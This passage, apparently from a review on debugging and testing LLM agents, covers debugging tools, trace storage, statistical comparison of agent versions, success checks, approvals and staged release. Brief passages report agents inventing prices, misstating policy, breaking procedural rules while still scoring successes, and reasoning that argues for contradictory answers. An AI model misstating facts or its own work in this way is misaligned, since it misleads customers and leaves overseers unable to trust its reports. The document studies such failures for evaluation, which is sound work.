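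Eight other participants then tried to correct one of the runs in 30 minutes, starting from a list of the errors the first group had found. Only two got the agents to produce the right answer. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. The participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. They gave the reset feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5.

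The ratings show that developers like being able to edit and resume, but not that AGDebugger helps them repair agents, because nobody in the second group worked without it. Participants were often unsure whether an edit or chance had changed the result. The agents had consistently failed these two tasks before, so the two successes are less likely to be luck, but the study doesn't report repeated runs of either edit. Both successful participants had changed early messages, but two cases are too few to establish that early edits work better. For a lasting repair, the developer still has to change a prompt or a program so that the agents write better messages themselves, and none of the participants changed an agent's configuration.

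### A flowchart for people who don't read logs

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for a wider group that includes designers and other specialists. The researchers first interviewed 12 practitioners, one of whom sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Their tool, XAgen, turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. An LLM judge grades the result of each task and explains the grade. The user can comment on the results, edit the agents' instructions and run the workflow again.

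Eight people from the researchers' organisation tried to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up to produce poor results. One workflow designed a web page and the other wrote the related-work section of an academic paper. In 20-minute sessions, each participant used XAgen for one workflow and raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial tracing tool, for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most, and some copied the judge's explanations into the agents' prompts.

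The XAgen study improves on the second part of the AGDebugger study by comparing its tool with an existing one. But the researchers measured only participants' opinions, not how quickly they found the faults or whether their corrections worked. The participants may also have favoured a tool made by colleagues. XAgen's features were always available together, so the study can't separate the value of the flowchart from that of the judge. The judge could also mislead users, since language models often blame the wrong step.

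### Lining up many runs

AGDebugger and XAgen start from a single run. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several runs of the same task, which may use different agents and tools to reach the same point. It lines the runs up by milestones called information nodes, each marking something the system has found out. In the refund system, "purchase date known" could be a node, whether an agent got the date from the database or from the customer.

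InconLens finds candidates for these nodes in the orchestrator's messages. It turns each message into an embedding and compares the lists of numbers for neighbouring messages, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A value below a set threshold suggests that the orchestrator has moved on to a new goal, so the program starts a new segment there. A language model then summarises the segments, and the program merges similar summaries. The developer can rename, split, merge or delete the resulting nodes. A diagram shows how many runs got from each node to the next, how many failed, and how many recovered after a failure.

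In a case study, one developer examined five runs in which Magentic-One had to rebalance an investment portfolio. The runs failed at different points. In some, the web agent kept returning to the same sites until a CAPTCHA blocked it. Others got further because the orchestrator switched to writing a script that fetched the prices. The developer suggested the orchestrator detect such loops and change its strategy sooner.

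That finding is useful, but none of the five runs completed the task. The case therefore can't show that InconLens helps explain why an agent succeeds in one run and fails in another, which is the problem Yan and colleagues set out to solve. The developer had also helped design the program.

Five other experts then worked through the same case in sessions of about 70 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental demand at 2.8 and their frustration at 2.2, both fairly low. They said the program saved time compared with reading logs, but the study had no comparison group and did not report whether they identified the causes correctly. The method also depends on a language model to judge whether a run has reached each node. It currently works only for systems with a central orchestrator, and runs that take very different routes may have few nodes in common.

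### Storage and private data

Full records grow quickly because each prompt repeats most of the one before. If the first prompt has b tokens and each pass adds g, the prompts of n passes contain this many tokens in total:

nb + g × n(n − 1)/2

If the first prompt of a run has 5,000 tokens and each later pass adds 1,000, the prompts for 40 passes total 980,000 tokens. The last prompt has 44,000 tokens and contains all the earlier ones, provided that the harness hasn't compacted or edited the history. The developer can therefore store each piece of text once and keep an ordered list of the pieces used in each call. This takes about a twentieth of the space needed to store every prompt in full, and still preserves the exact input.

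The same text may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop has to decide who can read the traces and when to delete them. It can also remove details before storing the traces, but this may destroy the evidence. A developer could still explain the wrong refund without the customer's name, but not without the dates. Replacing each name with a fixed code, such as "customer 12", lets the developer follow the same person through the run.

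### Actions and reasoning that a replay can't restore

AGDebugger can't undo a sent email, and even reversible states may be hard to copy. For the web agent, it saves only the page's address and scroll position, because restoring everything that was running on the page would be impractical. The page may have changed by the time the agent resumes.

A trace also doesn't always show whether an action took place. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client that loses the connection while waiting for a result has to send the request again with a new ID. If the connection breaks after `issue_refund` has paid but before the result arrives, the trace contains a failed call and a repeat, and the developer has to check the payment records to find out whether the first call paid the refund. Because the request ID changes, the payment system needs an identifier that stays the same, such as a refund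 number in the tool's arguments, to recognise the duplicate.

The model's reasoning may be missing too, because some providers return only a summary of it or nothing. A trace might then show that the model used 2,000 reasoning tokens before it approved the refund, but not what they contained. If the original model had its earlier reasoning in its context and the developer can't save it, a run resumed from a checkpoint starts from a different input. The Claude Code bug, which deleted old reasoning and made the agent forgetful, suggests that this can change the agent's behaviour.

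Visible reasoning isn't a dependable explanation either. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models argued coherently for "yes" both times. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, both now old models. If the payments agent's reasoning contains the sentence "The order is within the limit", the developer should still check whether the agent's input included the purchase date.

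## Testing agents and limiting variation in deployment

After repairing an agent, a developer has to find out whether the new version works better than the old one, and to limit the damage if it doesn't. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how working teams do this. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 responses to an online survey. Their main survey figures come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so each figure has its own sample:

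| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a human intervenes | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| An LLM judge checks them | 52% | 31 surveyed systems |
| The agent follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team has no set of test tasks with expected results | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

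Pan and colleagues write that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows how many use human evaluation, not how many depend primarily on it. Reliability was the main difficulty. A category combining it with robustness and scalability was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance.

The data in *Measuring Agents in Production* are from 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. In a summary for the paper's ICML 2026 version, the team calls the best agents "deliberately simple". The study can't show that simplicity made them succeed, because it has no comparison group of failed agents, which may have been just as simple.

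### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a new prompt lowers the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 87%. To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, a developer needs about this many independent runs of each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 90% and 87%, the result is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131)/0.0009, or about 1,770 runs per version. Larger drops are much easier to detect:

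| Drop from 90% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 89% | 14,750 |
| 87% | 1,770 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 70% | 60 |

With 100 runs per version, the developer would detect the drop to 87% only about 10% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would change the decision to release. If the test is too small to detect that difference, the developer should report no verdict instead of calling the versions equal.

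*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. The 100 runs are meant to detect a 10-point drop in success rate with 90% power. That is about right for comparing one version with a fixed target of 90%, but comparing two versions would take about 210 runs of each, even with a one-sided test.

Sequential testing needs fewer runs because the developer checks the evidence after each one and can stop early. The developer divides the probability of the results so far at an 80% success rate by their probability at a 90% success rate. This ratio starts at 1. A failure doubles it (0.2/0.1), and a success multiplies it by 8/9 (0.8/0.9). The developer rejects the new version when the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits keep the chance of rejecting an agent that succeeds 90%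 of the time at about 5%, and the chance of accepting one that succeeds 80% of the time at about 20%. The test can end after four runs if they all fail, or after 14 if they all succeed.

In Bhardwaj's experiments with his own tool, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. The reduction is smaller when the true success rate lies between the two values. If the budget runs out before the ratio reaches either limit, the tool returns "inconclusive".

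### Repeats are not new tasks

Ten repeats of the request about order 4417 show how reliably the agent handles that order, but say little about how it would handle a lost parcel. If N runs include m repeats of each task, they are worth only this many independent runs:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. For Agent A from the earlier example, which has a 90% chance of success on every case, ρ is 0 and repeating a task is as informative as running a new one. For Agent B, which always succeeds on nine cases in ten and always fails on the tenth, ρ is 1 and repeating a task adds no information.

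Data from Bjarnason and colleagues give a realistic value for ρ. In one of their set-ups, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a 500-task coding benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points over ten repeats. If each repeat had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or about 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation is about half that, so the observed variance is about a quarter as large. Differences between tasks account for the other three quarters, so ρ is about 0.75. At that value, 36 repeats of 50 tasks make 1,800 runs but give only as much information as 1,800/(1 + 35 × 0.75) ≈ 66 independent runs.

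Repeated runs are enough if the developer cares only about a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change on their 500 tasks typically takes nine repeats of the whole benchmark for each agent (4,500 runs), and detecting a 1-point change takes 36 (18,000 runs).

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

In a paired test, both versions attempt the same tasks, so a lucky choice of easy tasks can't favour one of them. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, counts only the tasks on which the versions differ. If the versions are equally good, the new one is as likely to gain a task as to lose one. With s as the share of tasks that change and d as the difference in success rates, the number of tasks needed is about

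n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

If the old version alone solves 4% of tasks and the new version alone solves 1%, s is 0.05 and d is 0.03. The developer then needs about 430 tasks, run once by each version, instead of 1,770. Pairing helps less when results vary at random. Two runs of an unchanged Agent A differ on 18% of cases, whereas two runs of Agent B never differ.

A paired comparison from single runs can still mislead. Jarmak describes a test in which one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another because of a large lead on one of five tasks. After three runs of each, the overall difference fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much a rerun would differ, so the researchers repeated both versions of every agent twice with one of their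 models.

The tasks in each pair also have to be identical. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, one version would have received a modified copy of the software project and the other the original, so the pairs weren't valid.

### Testing consistency itself

A developer may also want to test whether an agent behaves consistently, whatever its success rate. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from June 2026, propose statistical tests for this. They run the agent on an original task and on variants with the same meaning. For each task, they calculate the average agreement U between pairs of results, which is 1 if all the results agree. Over M tasks with average agreement Ū and standard deviation σ, the test statistic is

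T = √M × (Ū − 1) / σ

They reject perfect consistency at the 5% level if T is below −1.645. Almost no real agent can meet this standard. With an average agreement of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 11 tasks are enough to reject perfect consistency. A single disagreement already disproves it, so the test adds little. (If there is no disagreement, σ is 0 and T is undefined.) It would be more useful to replace the 1 with an acceptable level, such as 0.9.

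Their second test is better suited to agents, because it separates the effect of a changed task from ordinary variation between runs. It compares sequences of actions:

D = similarity within original runs + similarity within changed runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If all three average similarities are 0.8, D is 0, and the change made no more difference than running the agent again. If the similarity between the groups falls to 0.5, D rises to 0.6.

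In experiments with two older agents, task outcomes (success or failure) still agreed 75 to 90% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Some changes to the task's environment did much more harm. When Raj and colleagues moved a coding problem's description into a simulated issue tracker, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 25%. It used similar kinds of action but in a different order. When they required function calls in XML instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1% because it wrote malformed XML. A developer who tests only paraphrases would miss such failures.

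### What to check after a run

All these calculations assume that the test can recognise success. A program can check the agent's final text, its sequence of tool calls or the resulting state of the database, and each check makes different mistakes:

| Check | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The agent writes "Your money is on its way" and the test expects "refund issued" | The agent announces a refund that it never paid |
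| Tool sequence | The agent checks the policy before looking up the order | The tools are right but the amount is wrong |
| Database state | The agent offers store credit, which the policy also allows | The agent pays the right amount without checking the policy |

State checks are usually the best evidence that a task is complete, but they don't show how the agent completed it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, reports that 27 to 78% of τ-bench successes broke a rule. Some agents invented prices or misstated the policy, neither of which changes the database. In the retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 68% to 61% when all successes counted, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only successes without violations did.

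Cao and colleagues also found errors in the benchmark. Some of its database checks rejected valid alternative solutions. In a few runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. The benchmark counted some of these runs as successes.

Checking the whole procedure can be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. A common violation was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which does not necessarily affect the customer. A test that failed every such run would hide the more serious violations.

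For the refund agent, the developer can combine the checks. The database must contain exactly one refund of 80 euros, and `check_policy` must come before `issue_refund`, but the order of the other calls doesn't matter. An LLM judge can compare the final message with the record, though it will make mistakes too. Cao and colleagues confirmed 89% of the 150 errors they checked from their GPT-5 judge's reports, but this doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

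### AgentFixer

Automatic checks can also suggest what to repair. For *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) built 15 tools that check for problems such as contradictory instructions, malformed output and actions that don't match the model's reasoning. They applied the tools to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system, on 24 tasks.

The reported detection rates were 64 to 88%, apparently as a share of model calls. Yet CUGA solved 14 of the 24 tasks with GPT-4o, so many of the flagged problems can't have caused a task to fail. Mulian and colleagues agree that models often recover from small deviations, and they sort the problems by severity. Without that sorting, a developer would have to find the few harmful problems among hundreds of harmless ones.

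The researchers then revised CUGA's prompts, for example by correcting examples that contradicted the instructions, and tested it on 204 web tasks from another benchmark:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in three runs | Tasks gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% → 45% | 47% → 52% | 10 / 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% → 35% | 38% → 46% | 12 / 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 30% → 34% | 35% → 42% | 8 / 2 |

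The last column allows a paired test. If the new prompts had no effect, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 10 to 1 would occur in about 1% of experiments. The figure is 8% for 12 to 4 and 11% for 8 to 2, so only GPT-4o's improvement is significant at the 5% level. The combined total of 30 gains and 7 losses is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three models attempted the same tasks and their results aren't independent. The columns are also inconsistent for Mistral, whose gains and losses imply a rise from 37% to 40%, not from 35% to 42%. The prompts probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

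Mulian and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain failed runs, first from the failed trace alone and then with another model's successful trace of the same task added. They judged the second explanation better in 12 of 26 cases and never worse. Developers can use the successful runs from repeated testing in this way with little extra work.

### Fixed workflows and step limits

Testing can't find every failure, so developers also restrict what an agent can do. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a workflow its developers had defined. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't skip or reorder the steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with automated tests.

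A fixed workflow limits what an agent can do. The refund workflow has no step for contacting the courier, so if a customer reports that the courier delivered the headphones to a neighbour, the agent has to hand the case to staff. Pan and colleagues describe this limit as a deliberate trade of capability for control, but they didn't measure how many failures it prevents.

A step limit caps the cost of a failed run by stopping an agent that repeats the same action, but it doesn't prevent an early mistake, such as a wrong refund at step 2. It also interrupts legitimate work. Software repairs often take more than 40 steps, so with a limit of ten, a person would have to intervene at least four times.

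### Approvals and safe repeats

An approval step lets the agent prepare an irreversible action but leaves the decision to a person. In one interviewed team, the agent recommends changes to live systems and engineers carry them out. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, approvals take about 33 hours of staff time a day. If only the 5% of refunds that are unusually large or differ from the purchase price need approval, this falls to less than two hours, but small mistakes then go through.

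Slow responses are often acceptable, and 66% of 53 surveyed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer. Delays are harder to accommodate for the five interviewed teams whose agents, including voice agents, had to respond in real time.

An approval step works only if the software enforces the reviewer's decision. Jarmak warns that a reviewer may record a rejection while the agent can still carry out the action. The reviewer also has to see the evidence. A reviewer who sees only "faulty headphones, 60-day rule" will approve the refund of a 75-day-old order, just as the payments agent did.

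Making operations safe to repeat prevents a double payment after a lost connection. The payment system can recognise a repeated request if the refund number stays the same. The harness has to create and save this number before the first attempt, because a model might invent a new one for the second. This takes some programming but adds almost no time to a run. If an outside service doesn't recognise repeated requests, the harness has to check whether the first one succeeded before trying again. These measures don't prevent the shop from paying an incorrect refund.

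### Voting over several runs

The shop can also run the agent three times and follow the majority. To avoid paying three times, it gives these runs only the tools that read data. Each run proposes a decision and an amount, and the harness carries out the winning proposal once. If a run makes the right yes-or-no decision with probability p, and the runs are independent, the majority is right with probability

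p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Correct in one run | Correct majority of three |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 35% |

Voting across three runs would improve Agent A from 90% to 97%. Agent B would stay at 90%, because all three runs fail on the same cases. Voting makes failure more likely on any case the agent usually gets wrong.

The coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that shared errors are common. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and failed 47.1% of tasks in all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have failed only about 12% of them all five times (0.656⁵). Voting among the five attempts could not solve the tasks it failed every time. Raj and colleagues also found data-processing tasks on which agents were consistently wrong.

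Runs share errors when they use the same misleading prompt or receive the same wrong tool result. If the order database contains the wrong purchase date, three runs that calculate correctly will all reach the same wrong decision. Using different models could reduce errors specific to one model, but not errors caused by wrong data.

Voting over three runs costs about three times as much as a single run, and if the runs are in parallel, the customer waits for the slowest. Voting is also difficult to apply to open-ended work such as programming, because two correct programs are rarely identical. For such tasks, a test that checks whether an answer is correct is more useful than a vote.

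### Gradual release

Many teams release an agent first to their own employees, who can spot errors and easily correct them. Fifty-two percent of the surveyed systems served internal users. But employees may ask easier or clearer questions than customers do, so developers still need to release the agent to the public gradually.

Suppose the shop gives the new prompt to 5% of its 1,000 daily customers, and staff check those 50 cases and 50 handled by the old version each day. They could detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% in about four days, but a drop to 87% would take about five weeks. Pairing can't shorten this, because each customer's request goes to only one version. With the smaller drop, the new version would make about 50 extra mistakes over those five weeks, compared with more than 1,000 if the shop had given it to everyone.

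The drawback is a five-week delay if the new version is better. Staff must also be able to tell quickly whether a decision was right. Pan and colleagues describe agents used in insurance whose errors appear only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A short trial of such agents might end before any errors are visible.

Huo and colleagues recommend preparing a way to return to the old version before the release begins, and setting alerts for warning signs such as repeated failed steps. Restoring the old prompt may not be enough if the provider has updated the model. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break agents built around the old model's behaviour.
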